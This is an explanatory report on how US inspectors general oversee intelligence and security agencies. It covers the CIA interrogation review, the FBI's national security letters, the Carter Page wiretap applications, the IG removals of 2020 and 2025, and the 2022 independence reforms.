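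In January 2026 someone filed an urgent-concern complaint about the agency's conduct. Fox asked several of the agency's offices, including its IG, for their records. When one of his investigators asked whether the agency's IG was reviewing the matter, the IG's office replied that it knew of no "responsive documents", although it had started its own review eight days before. On the 14th day Fox had to decide whether the complaint was urgent and appeared credible, but he was not confident that his staff had the evidence they needed.

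This account calls for some caution. The other agency's side is not public, and the complaint concerned that agency's treatment of staff at the DNI's office, where Fox himself had recently worked. The mistaken reply could have been carelessness rather than obstruction. But delays also occurred in other cases. The ICIG's office received 52 urgent-concern complaints in the last five fiscal years, and Fox found "systemic delays and coordination problems" in how it had handled them.

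Fox called a right of access without enforcement "merely ornamental". He asked Congress for explicit power to inspect all systems, whatever their classification or compartment, including novel technologies, which would presumably cover AI. His office also wants secure connections, which would have to be built and funded, so that it can search other agencies' records itself.

These connections would deal with the problem more directly than the arrest powers Fox also wants, since his investigators would no longer have to ask the people they are investigating for information. But they would carry a security risk. Brenner blamed the information-sharing systems built after 2001 for much of what Edward Snowden was able to take from the NSA. A connection from one small office into 18 intelligence elements would be an attractive target for a foreign spy. Congress could limit the risk by giving only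 a few investigators access and having the system log every search, but someone outside the agencies under review should also be able to read the logs.

### Looking for a program that may not exist

Claims that officials have hidden a program from both IGs and Congress are even harder to handle. David Grusch, a former Air Force officer who worked at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, made such a claim after being assigned to a Pentagon task force on unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP), the government's term for what most people call UFOs. He alleged that officials and contractors had for decades run a secret program to recover and copy craft of "non-human" origin, and had kept it from proper congressional oversight.

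Grusch went to the Pentagon's IG in 2021 and filed an urgent-concern complaint with the ICIG in May 2022. One of his lawyers was Charles McCullough, who had been the first ICIG. In June 2023, his former law firm, Compass Rose, said the ICIG had found urgent and credible his claim that someone had inappropriately concealed information from Congress. The complaint did not cover the specifics of what he was by then saying in public. His supporters often describe the finding more broadly, saying that the ICIG found his claims credible.

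A finding that a complaint "appears credible" does not establish that the program it describes exists. In September 2023 Thomas Monheim, then inspector general of the intelligence community, told House members that his office had not audited, inspected or reviewed any alleged program on unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP) under the authority of the Director of National Intelligence.

Grusch had already testified in public at a House oversight subcommittee hearing in July 2023. He said under oath that he had interviewed more than 40 witnesses over four years and had been denied access to the program. He had not seen any craft himself, and said he could give names and locations only in a classified setting. Monheim briefed members of the oversight committee behind closed doors in January 2024, and they disagreed afterward about how much they had learned.

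Lawful secrecy can look the same as unlawful concealment. If a member of Congress has never heard of a SAP, officials may be hiding it illegally, or they may have told only the chairs and ranking members of the defense committees, as the law allows for a waived program. An IG can do more than most members to find out which, because the IG's staff can ask for the list of SAPs, interview the people a complainant names and trace the money. But a weapons program may be outside the ICIG's jurisdiction, and no search can prove that the list is complete.

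In December 2022 Congress also let people report UAP programs to the Pentagon's All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO) despite any secrecy agreement they had signed. A year later it barred the use of intelligence funds for UAP activities under special access limits unless the DNI had given Congress the details. Legislators can impose a funding condition without knowing whether a program exists, but enforcing it still depends on someone inside noticing and reporting a breach.

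AARO reported in March 2024 that it had found no evidence that the government or any company possessed extraterrestrial technology. It concluded that some of the programs witnesses had named did not exist, and that others were real, highly sensitive programs that the witnesses had wrongly linked to UAP. AARO belongs to the department that Grusch accused, so its findings will not satisfy everyone. But his public case rests on what other people told him, and he has produced nothing that outsiders can check. An IG with no stake in the Pentagon's programs and full access to the list of them would have been a better judge than either AARO or Grusch.

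## What have inspectors general told Congress about secret programs?

IGs have written some of the most detailed accounts Congress has of secret programs that went wrong. The best known is a May 2004 report by John Helgerson, the CIA's IG, on how the agency had held and questioned terrorism suspects since September 2001.

### The CIA's secret prisons

The CIA captured its first senior al-Qaeda prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, in March 2002. That August, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) advised that ten "enhanced interrogation techniques" would not break the law against torture. One was waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a cloth on a prisoner's face to make him feel that he is drowning.

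Helgerson's office heard about the program only in November, after a prisoner died. By then the CIA had held at least 22 people, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). In January 2003 the CIA's head of operations told the office that staff might have used unapproved techniques on another prisoner, Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri. Some employees were also worried about human rights violations. Helgerson opened a review that month.

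*Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities* (2004), by the CIA Office of Inspector General, reports that Inspector General John Helgerson's staff reviewed 92 videotapes and counted 83 applications of the waterboard to Abu Zubaydah, most of them shorter than ten seconds. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) had relied on the CIA's assurance that interrogators would not repeat the techniques to a "substantial" degree. Interrogators had also poured large volumes of water continuously, while OLC's opinion described small, controlled amounts. A CIA lawyer who watched the tapes a few months earlier had reported no departure from the guidance. The count can't be repeated because the CIA destroyed the tapes in 2005.

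The review also described acts that headquarters had not approved. A CIA officer with no training as an interrogator cocked an unloaded handgun close to al-Nashiri's head and revved a power drill while the detainee stood naked and hooded. Other officers staged mock executions. Helgerson referred the handgun and drill incidents to the Justice Department, which declined to prosecute.

Helgerson wrote that the program had helped to identify and capture other terrorists, and that guidance to interrogators had improved considerably. But he found it hard to determine whether particular techniques had produced information that the CIA could not have obtained otherwise. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that CIA staff had given his office inaccurate information, including about the program's effectiveness, and that his review repeated it. This is a serious weakness of internal oversight,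 because Congress may trust an agency's claim more when it comes from the IG.

Another common criticism is that IGs go easy on the agencies their careers depend on, as the Iran-Contra committees believed the CIA's inspectors had done. Helgerson wrote the harshest official account of the program then available, even though he had spent most of his working life at the CIA.

### Who in Congress saw the review?

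Tenet, the CIA's director, sent the review to the chairs and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees on June 22, 2004, more than six weeks after Helgerson finished it. He asked the four members in an accompanying letter (CIA, 2004) to restrict access to the review. CIA officials briefed them in July, according to a timeline in emptywheel's *Helgerson's Hints* (2009).

The CIA had been briefing the committees' leaders on the techniques since September 2002. Its general counsel told Helgerson's staff that nobody at the early 2003 briefings had expressed concern. But John Rockefeller, who became the Senate committee's vice chair that year, wrote in *Additional Views* that the briefings offered little or no insight, that the CIA rejected follow-up questions, and that at times he could not consult his own staff.

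In 2005 Rockefeller requested more than 100 documents cited in Helgerson's review, but the CIA refused to provide them. The other members of the Senate committee received no information about the program until September 6, 2006, the day President Bush announced it. By then, 117 of the 119 known prisoners had entered CIA custody. For more than two years, the senators who had read the review could not openly seek support from most of the committee.

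The review had more effect inside the executive branch, at least for a while. Tenet told the four members that he had suspended every technique except ordinary questioning until officials had reviewed the program's policy and legal basis. The law professor Shirin Sinnar wrote in *Inspectors General and National Security Oversight* (2012) that the review reportedly contributed to OLC's decision to withdraw its legal support, but that OLC approved harsh methods again under new leadership. President Obama banned them in January 2009. Later that year Attorney General Eric Holder reopened criminal investigations, saying the review had helped convince him to do so. The investigations ended in 2012 without charges.

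Helgerson's work also helped Congress years later. When the Senate committee studied the program between 2009 and 2012, a criminal investigation kept its staff from interviewing CIA officers, so they used interviews that Helgerson's office had recorded years earlier. MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014) reported that John Brennan, who became CIA director in 2013, called the resulting study a "prosecutor's brief". The interviews can be valuable even to someone who shares his doubts about the committee's conclusions.

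### The director investigates the inspector general

In 2005 Porter Goss, Tenet's successor, asked Helgerson in writing not to start further reviews of the interrogation program until he had finished those under way. Because this was a request and not a formal order to stop, the law did not require Goss to explain it to the intelligence committees.

Michael Hayden, who had moved from the NSA to the CIA, went further in 2007 and ordered an inquiry into Helgerson's office. He gave the job to Robert Deitz, an aide who had been his general counsel at the NSA. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that senior operations officers had complained to Hayden that Helgerson criticized them unfairly in his reviews of the secret prisons. Some employees also said Helgerson's investigations dragged on for years. Frederick Hitz, a former CIA inspector general, saw a conflict of interest and called the inquiry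 "a terrible idea", according to the ABA Journal's *CIA Investigator Investigated*. When someone later sued for records of the decision to open the inquiry, the CIA told the court it had found none.

The Los Angeles Times' *CIA places controls on its inspector general* reported that the inquiry ended in early 2008 with several changes. A new "quality control officer" would check that reports included evidence in favor of the people under investigation. An ombudsman would hear complaints about the office, and employees would be able to read draft reports. Hayden said Helgerson had chosen to make the changes, although Helgerson had privately expressed concern about the inquiry. A Democratic aide on the Senate intelligence committee thought most of the changes looked "innocuous".

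IGs can overreach, and officers whose careers are at risk should be able to answer an accusation before it reaches Congress. Most of the changes were reasonable ways to allow this. But Hayden led the agency that Helgerson was still investigating, and future IGs could see what might happen if they wrote a critical report.

An outside body would be a better judge of such complaints. CIGIE's Integrity Committee reviews allegations against IGs and their senior staff, but it works slowly. In June 2026 GAO found that the committee had missed certain deadlines in 76 percent of cases, according to Government Executive's *Who watches the watchdogs?* (2026).

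### The search of the Senate's files

The Senate committee's study led to another case for the CIA's IG. The CIA had insisted that committee staff read its records in a building it leased, on a computer network it ran. The staff had their own section of the network. In January 2014 CIA officials searched that section because they suspected that the staff had obtained internal documents they were not supposed to have. Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, told the Senate that March that she had learned of the search on January 15 (Feinstein 2014, *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report*). Brennan publicly rejected the accusation that the CIA had spied on the committee.

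David Buckley, Helgerson's successor, opened an investigation at the end of January and reported on July 18. He found that two CIA lawyers and three computer specialists had improperly accessed the Senate's files or caused others to do so. Even after Brennan ordered a halt, the CIA's Office of Security searched all the Senate investigators' emails on the network by keyword and read some of them, according to Reuters' *CIA concedes it spied on U.S. Senate investigators, apologizes*. Buckley also found that the CIA had relied on inaccurate information when it asked the Justice Department to investigate the Senate staff for possible crimes. The CIA had accused them of exploiting a flaw in the network's search tool, but a Senate staffer had told the CIA about the flaw in November 2012, as emptywheel's *How CIA Criminalized a Senate Staffer Google Search* (2015) recounted.

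Congress already knew about the search, so Buckley mainly helped by settling most of the factual dispute. Feinstein could not have settled it herself, because the evidence was on the CIA's computers. Brennan apologized to the committee's leaders within two weeks.

Brennan then asked former senator Evan Bayh to chair a board on whether to discipline the five employees. Buckley could report misconduct but had no say in its consequences. Three of the board's five members were CIA officers. The board cleared all five employees, partly because the rules for the shared network were unclear and a message at each login warned users that the CIA might monitor them. That is a fair argument against punishing individuals but a weaker defense of the search, since a standard login warning hardly amounts to the Senate's consent.

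### The FBI's letters

The Justice Department's IG has produced the clearest error counts. When Congress renewed the Patriot Act in 2006, it ordered the IG, Glenn Fine, to review how the FBI used national security letters, which let it demand phone, bank or internet records without asking a judge.

Fine reported in March 2007 that the FBI had made about 143,000 requests from 2003 to 2005. His staff checked 293 letters in 77 investigative files and found 22 possible violations that the FBI had not identified. The FBI itself had identified only 26 nationwide in the same three years. Fine also found that the FBI's regular reports to Congress had understated how many requests it made.

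He also found that on more than 700 occasions, FBI staff had sent phone companies "exigent letters", which the law did not provide for at all. The letters asked for records at once, citing an emergency. Often there was no emergency, and many letters falsely stated that the FBI had already requested subpoenas. The people whose records the FBI obtained did not know, so they could not sue.

Sinnar noted that the FBI sharply reduced its use of exigent letters once staff knew that Fine was investigating, and banned them after he reported. The FBI also set up a compliance office and a computer system to track national security letters. But it later claimed a new legal basis for asking companies to hand over phone records voluntarily. Fine asked Congress to control that authority, but it had not done so by 2012.

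### Seventeen errors

In December 2019 Fine's successor, Michael Horowitz, reported on four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. A secret court had approved all four after hearing only the government's side. Horowitz found 17 significant errors or omissions, seven of them in the first application. An FBI lawyer had altered an email about Page's past relationship with the CIA and later pleaded guilty to doing so.

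The House intelligence committee had already examined the first applications and split along party lines, with its Republicans and Democrats publishing contradictory memos in early 2018. Horowitz's report supported the Republicans' complaint that the applications were misleading. But he also found that the FBI had sufficient reason to open its investigation of the campaign, and he found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had influenced that decision. His report did not fully support either party's account, which is a good reason to trust it.

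The FBI's director ordered more than 40 changes to its procedures. Horowitz then checked whether the Page case was unusual by sampling 29 other applications. The FBI could not find the supporting files for four of them. In the other 25, his staff found an average of about 20 facts per application that the files contradicted or did not support. After following up, the government told the court that the 29 applications contained 209 errors, only four of which it considered material. Horowitz's count therefore reflected poor record-keeping more than false evidence. But the judges who received the applications with material errors had no other source of facts. In 2024 Congress restricted the use of press reports and political opposition research in such applications.

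These reports also show why critics complain that IGs act late. Fine reported about four years after the FBI began sending exigent letters, and Horowitz more than three years after the first Page application. An IG has to establish facts from records and interviews, which will always take longer than leaking. But the start of Fine's review was enough to change the FBI's behavior, and Horowitz's sample covered applications that might otherwise have become the model for later ones.

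### Sinnar's five cases

*Protecting Rights from Within?*, a 2013 law review article by Sinnar, examined five IG reviews at four agencies. Two were the CIA interrogation review and the Justice Department review of national security letters. The other three covered the detention of hundreds of immigrants after the September 11 attacks, the military's monitoring of protests, and the government's transfer of Maher Arar, a Canadian citizen, to Syria. Sinnar asked how independent and thorough each review was and what it achieved for people's rights.

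The reviews varied considerably. The best exposed violations of the law that no court had examined, and led agencies to tighten their internal procedures in detailed ways that a judge might not have known enough to order. But even these brought no remedy for most victims and no consequences for the most senior officials.

Sinnar's cases show that IGs sometimes judge policy, though many people think of them as auditors who only count waste. In 2003 Fine criticized the detention of immigrants as unfair, even though OLC had approved it and a court was still considering whether it was lawful. His criticism helped some former detainees obtain a settlement.

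The IGs did not decide in any of the five reviews whether the government had violated the Constitution. They checked conduct against statutes, regulations and internal rules, or judged whether it was proper. Helgerson found that interrogators had gone beyond OLC's opinion on waterboarding, which is a separate question from whether the opinion was right. The NSA's IG had the same difficulty with the warrantless surveillance program. If the lawyers approve something unlawful, an IG may accurately tell Congress that everyone followed the rules.

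Sinnar recommended modest reforms, such as letting IGs subpoena former officials to testify. She did not want IGs to be able to enforce their recommendations, because she thought their lack of power helped them criticize freely. Her argument is plausible, but five cases cannot prove it. All five are also reviews that an IG chose or was told to conduct, so they reveal little about programs that no IG examined.

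### Does it matter who holds the post?

In the Brookings paper *Political appointees as barriers to government efficiency and effectiveness* (2016), Hudak and Wallack tried to measure how effective IGs were across many agencies. They found that IGs were less effective in agencies with more political appointees. The effect of Senate-confirmed appointees was more than four times greater where the IG's office was understaffed for the size of its agency. Hudak and Wallack acknowledged that effectiveness is hard to define, since IGs also deter misconduct, and nobody sees the misconduct they prevent. The difficulty is greater in secret agencies, where much of an IG's work is classified.

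The evidence on acting IGs is mixed. Between fiscal years 2007 and 2016, 53 of the 64 offices under the 1978 Act had at least one vacancy, and the total time without a permanent IG ranged from about two weeks to six years. For a 2018 report, GAO surveyed the 52 permanent IGs in office in August 2017, nine acting IGs who had served during long vacancies, and a random sample of staff who had worked under an acting IG. The acting IGs and staff generally reported no effect on their ability to do their work. Most of the permanent IGs who answered did not think acting IGs were inherently less independent, but most thought they appeared less independent, especially if they were applying for the permanent job.

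Acting IGs have an obvious reason to rate their own work well, and a survey cannot count the inquiries that an office never opened. Danielle Brian of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told a Senate committee that some offices complete as many audits and investigations under acting IGs as under permanent ones. But she also warned, in *Testimony of Danielle Brian*, that a long vacancy often greatly harms an office's independence. Both can be true, because an acting IG can complete as many routine audits while avoiding the one inquiry that would anger the agency head. GAO's survey also left out the CIA's IG and the ICIG, who work under separate laws, so it offers little guidance on the offices where a missed inquiry would be hardest to notice.

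## What happened in the removals of 2020?

Over six weeks in the spring of 2020, President Trump removed two Senate-confirmed inspectors general (IGs), replaced two acting ones, and chose a nominee to replace the deputy running a fifth office. His lawyers defended the removals partly by citing what Ronald Reagan and Barack Obama had done.

### Reagan in 1981

Trump's explanation to Congress used wording that goes back to Reagan's mass removal of January 20, 1981. Reagan (1981), in his *Letter to the Speaker of the House and the President Pro Tempore*, wrote that it was "vital that I have the fullest confidence" in every IG, as in anyone he appointed with the Senate's consent. He invited the people he had removed to compete for their old jobs. He also offered to consider letting any who were in the middle of investigations stay involved.

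Edwin Harper, the deputy head of the White House budget office, explained the decision to L. H. Fountain's House subcommittee that April. According to GAO's *Review of Circumstances of the Mass Removal of Statutory Inspectors General* (1981), Harper said that each new president was entitled to dismiss the previous one's appointees. As far as he knew, nobody had consulted Congress or the incoming agency heads. By the end of June the Senate had confirmed only three new IGs.

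Fountain said Reagan's decision to bring back five of the former IGs had eased his concerns. But he thought the removals had done more serious damage by making IGs look like political appointees who expect to leave with each administration. The Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025) explains that later presidents, until 2025, left IGs in place when they took office.

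### Obama and Gerald Walpin

Gerald Walpin was the IG of the Corporation for National and Community Service, which runs the AmeriCorps volunteer program. His office had investigated whether Kevin Johnson had misused AmeriCorps grants at a school he founded. Johnson, a former basketball star who described himself as a friend of Obama, had since become mayor of Sacramento. Walpin objected to a settlement that made Johnson and the school eligible for federal money again.

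On June 10, 2009, Norman Eisen, a White House lawyer, phoned Walpin and gave him an hour to resign or be fired. Walpin refused, and the same day the White House put him on paid leave and cut off his access to his office, staff and email. Obama's notice reached Congress only on June 11. It repeated Reagan's phrase about "fullest confidence" and gave no other reason. As a senator, Obama had cosponsored the 2008 legislation that required 30 days' notice.

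Members of both parties objected. Claire McCaskill, a Democratic senator close to Obama, said loss of confidence "is not a sufficient reason", according to Government Executive's *Ousted IG cited for behavior, absences from Washington* (2009). Eisen then wrote to senators that Walpin had seemed "confused, disoriented" at a board meeting in May, and that the corporation's bipartisan board had unanimously asked for a review. Walpin said board members had disagreed with him about the Johnson case and kept interrupting him.

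In *The Firing of the Inspector General* (Senate Finance Committee and House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, 2009), Republican staff for Senator Chuck Grassley and Representative Darrell Issa disputed the White House's account. They found that Eisen had apparently relied on the board's chair and two agency officials whom Walpin had criticized, and that nobody had asked Walpin for his side. The IGs' own Integrity Committee cleared Walpin of a separate complaint by a federal prosecutor, as Hot Air's *Walpin vindicated, will demand job back* (2009) noted. The board's worries may have been sincere, since its Democratic chair and Republican vice chair both supported the removal. But a review that didn't include Walpin's side was a poor way to judge whether he was failing at his job or merely inconvenient.

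Walpin sued to get his job back and lost. In *Walpin v. Corporation for National and Community Services* (Henderson, 2011), a federal appeals court held that paid leave was not removal. Walpin stayed on the payroll until July 18, more than 30 days after the notice, and the law gave him "no right to continued duty performance" in the meantime. The court also held that a president who reported losing confidence had given a reason, and that the law did not clearly require more detail.

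Walpin's case was harder to win because he had asked for a type of court order that judges grant only when the legal duty is beyond dispute. Even so, the ruling gave later presidents a court-accepted way to remove an IG, by sending Congress one sentence about lost confidence and putting the IG on leave the same day.

### Five offices in six weeks

| Official | Date and legal status | Reason given to Congress | Work under way | Replacement |
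|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Atkinson | April 3; Senate-confirmed ICIG | Lost "fullest confidence" | Not made public | Thomas Monheim, general counsel of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency |
| Glenn Fine | April 7; acting Pentagon IG | None required | Preparing to lead oversight of pandemic spending | Sean O'Donnell, IG of the Environmental Protection Agency |
| Christi Grimm | May 1; deputy running the IG's office at Health and Human Services | None required | Reviews of the pandemic response | Jason Weida, a federal prosecutor, whom the Senate never confirmed |
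| Mitch Behm | May 15; acting Transportation IG | None required | An inquiry into the transportation secretary, according to House Democrats | Howard Elliott, head of the department's pipeline safety agency |
| Steve Linick | May 15; Senate-confirmed State Department IG | Lost "fullest confidence" | Five inquiries concerning the department | Stephen Akard, director of the department's Office of Foreign Missions |

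### Atkinson's 30 days

Trump told the intelligence committees late on a Friday night that he would remove Atkinson in 30 days. Jalonick and Riechmann (2020) reported in *Trump fires watchdog who handled Ukraine complaint* that Atkinson learned of the decision that night and went on leave immediately.

The leave defeated much of the purpose of the notice, because Atkinson kept his title but no longer ran the office. Adam Schiff, who chaired the House intelligence committee, had to ask Richard Grenell, the new acting director of national intelligence (DNI), whether he had blocked any of the office's work. Law & Crime reported that the committee was also examining whether Trump had removed Atkinson to curb open investigations.

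Trump's letter did not mention the complaint about his call with Ukraine's president, but he discussed it at a White House briefing the next day. He called Atkinson "a total disgrace", according to Axios' *Trump ousting intelligence community inspector general* (2020), and said he had done "a terrible job" by taking what Trump called a fake report to Congress. In a statement quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020), Atkinson said it was "hard not to think" that he had lost the president's confidence for doing his legal duty.

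A president could reasonably have disagreed with Atkinson's reading of the law, as the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) did. But Atkinson told the committees only that the complaint existed and had not been forwarded, and did not give them the complaint itself. Trump's remarks are therefore good evidence that he punished an IG for informing Congress.

Monheim, the replacement, was harder to criticize. He came from an agency that the ICIG helps oversee, but he was a career intelligence lawyer, and he still held the post in 2023 under President Biden.

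### What the Linick investigations established

Trump removed Linick, the State Department's IG since 2013, at the direct request of Secretary of State Mike Pompeo, who acknowledged recommending the removal. Three congressional committees began investigating. On June 3, while Linick was on leave but still formally the IG, members and staff interviewed him for about seven hours.

Axios' *Fired IG says he was working on 5 investigations into State Department* (2020) lists the five inquiries that Linick told Congress his office had been conducting. One was about whether Pompeo had misused department staff. Another examined his use of emergency powers in 2019 to sell weapons to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates over objections in Congress. The others covered a visa program, people in the protocol office and an award for women. The Hill's *Ousted State IG says he doesn't know status of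 Pompeo investigations* reported that Linick could not say whether his former office was still pursuing the inquiries into Pompeo. The notice period had given Congress time to question him, but he was on leave and no longer had access to that information.

Linick also testified that Brian Bulatao, the department's undersecretary for management and a longtime friend of Pompeo, had repeatedly tried to "bully" him and told him that his office should not be investigating the arms sale, according to Good Morning America. The law barred even Pompeo from ordering Linick to drop the inquiry.

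Bulatao gave a different reason for the removal, a pattern of leaks. As an example, he cited a Daily Beast article about a forthcoming report by Linick's office on senior officials' conduct. Linick denied that his office was the source. He told the committees that the Pentagon's IG had investigated the leak and cleared him and his staff, according to NBC News' *Ousted State Department watchdog says top officials lobbied him not to probe*.

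Pompeo denied knowing that Linick was investigating him or his wife, but Linick testified that several of Pompeo's senior aides, including Bulatao, knew about both the staff inquiry and the arms-sale inquiry. The timing was also suspicious. According to Nextgov's *Fired State Department IG cites 'bullying' from senior officials* (2020), Trump removed Linick eight days after members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked for an update on the arms-sale inquiry.

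In September the committee questioned Bulatao and two other officials close to Pompeo, and Democrats accused them of a cover-up, according to Roll Call's *Democrats accuse Pompeo allies of cover up over IG firing* (2020). Pompeo refused to appear. The evidence shows that he asked for the removal of an official who was investigating him, his closest aides knew about the investigations, and the leak explanation was weak. It does not prove that he wanted to stop the investigations, which would require evidence of what he knew and intended.

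Linick's removal did not end his office's inquiries. In August 2020 the office reported that the emergency declaration behind the arms sale was legal, but it criticized the department's handling of the risk to civilians, according to Courthouse News. In April 2021, after Pompeo had left office, it found that he and his wife had broken ethics rules by asking staff for personal favors more than 100 times. Career staff can continue an inquiry without their IG, but Congress cannot count on that happening.

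### Replacing the people who were filling in

Trump did not need to give notice before replacing Fine and Behm, because the notice rule covered only permanent IGs. When an IG's post is vacant, the Vacancies Reform Act normally makes the deputy the acting IG, but it also lets the president choose certain other officials instead, including people the Senate has confirmed for other jobs. The president could therefore replace an acting IG immediately and without explaining why.

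In late March 2020, his fellow IGs chose Fine, a former Justice Department IG who had exposed the FBI's misuse of national security letters, to lead a new committee overseeing about $2 trillion in pandemic relief. He lost that appointment because he lost his acting post at the Pentagon, as the New York City Bar Association's *Protecting the Independence of the Federal Inspector General Offices* (2020) noted. His replacement at the Pentagon, O'Donnell, kept his post at the Environmental Protection Agency. This raised little conflict of interest, because O'Donnell had no part in running the Pentagon, but it left him in charge of two demanding offices, including one of the largest in the government.

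Elliott's appointment at the Transportation Department created much worse conflicts of interest. He remained head of the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, so he would oversee audits of the agency he ran and any inquiry into his boss in that job, Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao. House Democrats said Behm's office had been investigating whether Chao favored Kentucky, which her husband, Mitch McConnell, represented in the Senate.

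Akard's position at the State Department was similar. He came from a post under Pompeo to lead an office that was investigating Pompeo. Making a program's manager the acting IG creates the conflict that the ban on IGs running programs is meant to prevent. Such an official can step aside from particular cases, but only after learning enough about a case to see the conflict. Employees may also hesitate to report a manager to an office now led by that manager or one of the manager's subordinates.

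Grimm's case was the most ordinary legally. On April 6 her office published a survey in which hospitals reported severe shortages of testing supplies and long waits for results. Trump called the report a "Fake Dossier" and accused Grimm of being an Obama appointee, although she had also served for eight years under George W. Bush, according to a letter from House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats. On May 1 he announced Weida as his choice for permanent IG. A president is supposed to fill a vacant IG post, and a nomination gave the Senate a vote. The Senate never confirmed Weida, so Grimm kept running the office. But because of the timing, other acting officials could see that they might lose their posts over an unwelcome report.

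### The White House's defense

Grassley and a bipartisan group of senators wrote to Trump on April 8 to ask for a fuller explanation of Atkinson's removal. Grassley wrote again on May 18 about Linick. Pat Cipollone, the White House counsel, replied to both letters on May 26 (White House, 2020). He argued that the Constitution gives the president the executive power, including the power to remove officers who exercise it. The 1978 Act also allows a president to remove an IG. Like Obama, Trump had told Congress in advance, in nearly the same words, and had used paid leave. The appeals court had approved both steps in Walpin's case.

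Cipollone suggested that even the notice was something of a courtesy. He quoted George H. W. Bush, who signed the law creating the CIA's statutory IG in 1989 and said at the time that he would explain any removal "as a matter of comity rather than statutory obligation". Cipollone also defended the three acting IGs as well qualified and said they would consult ethics officials about their duties.

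Cipollone's argument that Trump had not broken the law as courts then read it was strong, but his argument about what Congress had intended was weaker. He quoted a 1977 House committee report stating that a president could remove an IG "at any time". However, Congress adopted the Senate's wording on removal, as Garvey showed, and the Senate committee had expected "some justification" beyond wanting to remove an IG who embarrassed the administration.

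The comparison with Walpin was also incomplete. The appeals court had noted that the 30 days were meant for a fuller discussion with Congress, and that this discussion had taken place in 2009. Eisen had sent senators specific allegations within a week of the notice. Cipollone's letter arrived more than three weeks after Atkinson's 30 days had run out, and gave lost confidence as the only reason for removing him. The only detail it added about Linick was that Pompeo had recommended his removal. On June 12, two days before Linick's 30 days ended, the White House (2020) sent Grassley a State Department letter offering a briefing.

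### What Congress did

Democrats treated the removals as retaliation. Four House chairs demanded Linick's reinstatement (House Oversight Committee, *Maloney, Engel, Connolly, and Castro Condemn Firing of State Department IG*, 2020).

Several Republicans also objected, though mostly to the lack of reasons. Grassley said Congress had been "crystal clear" that a president must explain a loss of confidence in writing, according to TribLive. Susan Collins, a Republican on the Senate intelligence committee, went further and said Atkinson's removal "was not warranted". Richard Burr, the committee's Republican chair, said only that an IG must be able to work free of internal or external pressure.

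None of this got the removed inspectors general reinstated. On May 15, the day Trump removed Linick, the House passed a pandemic relief bill that would have allowed the removal of inspectors general only for listed causes, but it never became law.

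## What did the 2022 reforms change, and did they hold in 2025?

Congress responded to the 2020 removals of IGs with the Securing Inspector General Independence Act, passed in December 2022 as part of the defense authorization bill. A president could still remove an IG for almost any reason, but had to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons, normally keep the IG at work during that period, and choose any acting IG from the staff of the IG offices. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 IGs by email without giving Congress notice or specific reasons. A federal judge found it obvious that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

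### What changed in 2022

Most of the Act's main provisions responded to something that had happened in 2020.

| What happened in 2020 | Rule since 2022 | What a president can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Trump told Congress only that he had lost confidence in Michael Atkinson and Steve Linick | At least 30 days before a removal, the president must give Congress a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" | Remove an IG for a reason that Congress thinks is a bad one |
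| Atkinson and Linick went on leave at once | The IG stays at work for the 30 days unless the president finds that this would pose a threat | Cite the vaguest kind of threat on the legal list |
| Officials from inside the Transportation and State departments became the acting IGs there | The IG's deputy takes over, unless the president picks a senior employee of an IG's office | Pick a more compliant person from another IG's office |
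| Linick could not tell Congress what had become of his inquiries | The acting IG must report on the office's unfinished work within 15 days | Hope that the acting IG plays down a sensitive inquiry |
| Three of the five offices had no permanent IG | A president who has nominated nobody after 210 days must explain why and give a target date | Leave the post empty and keep explaining |

The rule on reasons ended the practice of reporting only a loss of confidence, which a court had accepted in Gerald Walpin's case. If the removal relates to an inquiry into the IG's own conduct, the president must also name the investigators and pass on any findings. But the reasons do not have to amount to good cause, as Waxman, Ogden, Volchok and colleagues (2025), the lawyers for eight of the dismissed IGs, acknowledged in their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*. The rule gives Congress a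 specific claim to check, but it restrains a president only if he or she cares what Congress finds.

The rule on leave was meant to make the 30-day notice period useful. According to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' report on the bill, *Inspector General Independence and Empowerment Act* (2022), a president may put an IG on leave during those 30 days only if the IG might harm someone, destroy evidence, damage government property or "otherwise jeopardize legitimate government interests". The president must explain the decision to Congress. If no removal is planned, the president must give 15 days' notice before putting an IG on leave, with the same exceptions.

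The rules on acting IGs are the most detailed. For the ICIG, the U.S. Code requires an acting IG other than the deputy to have worked in an IG's office for at least 90 days of the previous year. Time as an acting IG does not count, so a president cannot install an outsider and use that service to meet the requirement. The president must give the reasons for the choice 30 days before it takes effect, and whoever is running the office stays in charge until then. No one may be the acting IG of two offices at once.

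These rules would have excluded Howard Elliott, Stephen Akard, and Thomas Monheim, who was an agency's general counsel when Trump chose him. Sean O'Donnell could still have taken over at the Pentagon because he was already an IG, but only after 30 days' notice.

The rules on reasons, leave and acting officials cover the ICIG. The amendment notes to *Inspector General for Agency* in the U.S. Code show that Congress added the same three protections to the CIA statute. Only the president may put the ICIG on leave, so a DNI under investigation cannot do it. The 210-day rule, as Government Executive (2022) quoted it, applies to any vacant IG post that needs a presidential nomination, including the ICIG and the CIA's IG.

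### The clause the Senate took out

The House had wanted to go further. In April 2021, Carolyn Maloney, a New York Democrat, introduced a bill that included for-cause protection, which would have let a president dismiss an IG only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty or misconduct. Losing confidence in the IG would not have been enough. The House passed the bill that June by 221 votes to 182.

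In November 2021 the Senate committee replaced the text with a version that left out the for-cause clause. Gary Peters, the committee's Democratic chair, and Rob Portman, its senior Republican, proposed the new version together, and nobody on the committee objected. Their compromise made political sense because the Senate was evenly divided and most bills there need 60 votes. A clause that had passed the House by only 39 votes would probably have failed in the Senate, and if it had become law, a court might have struck it down.

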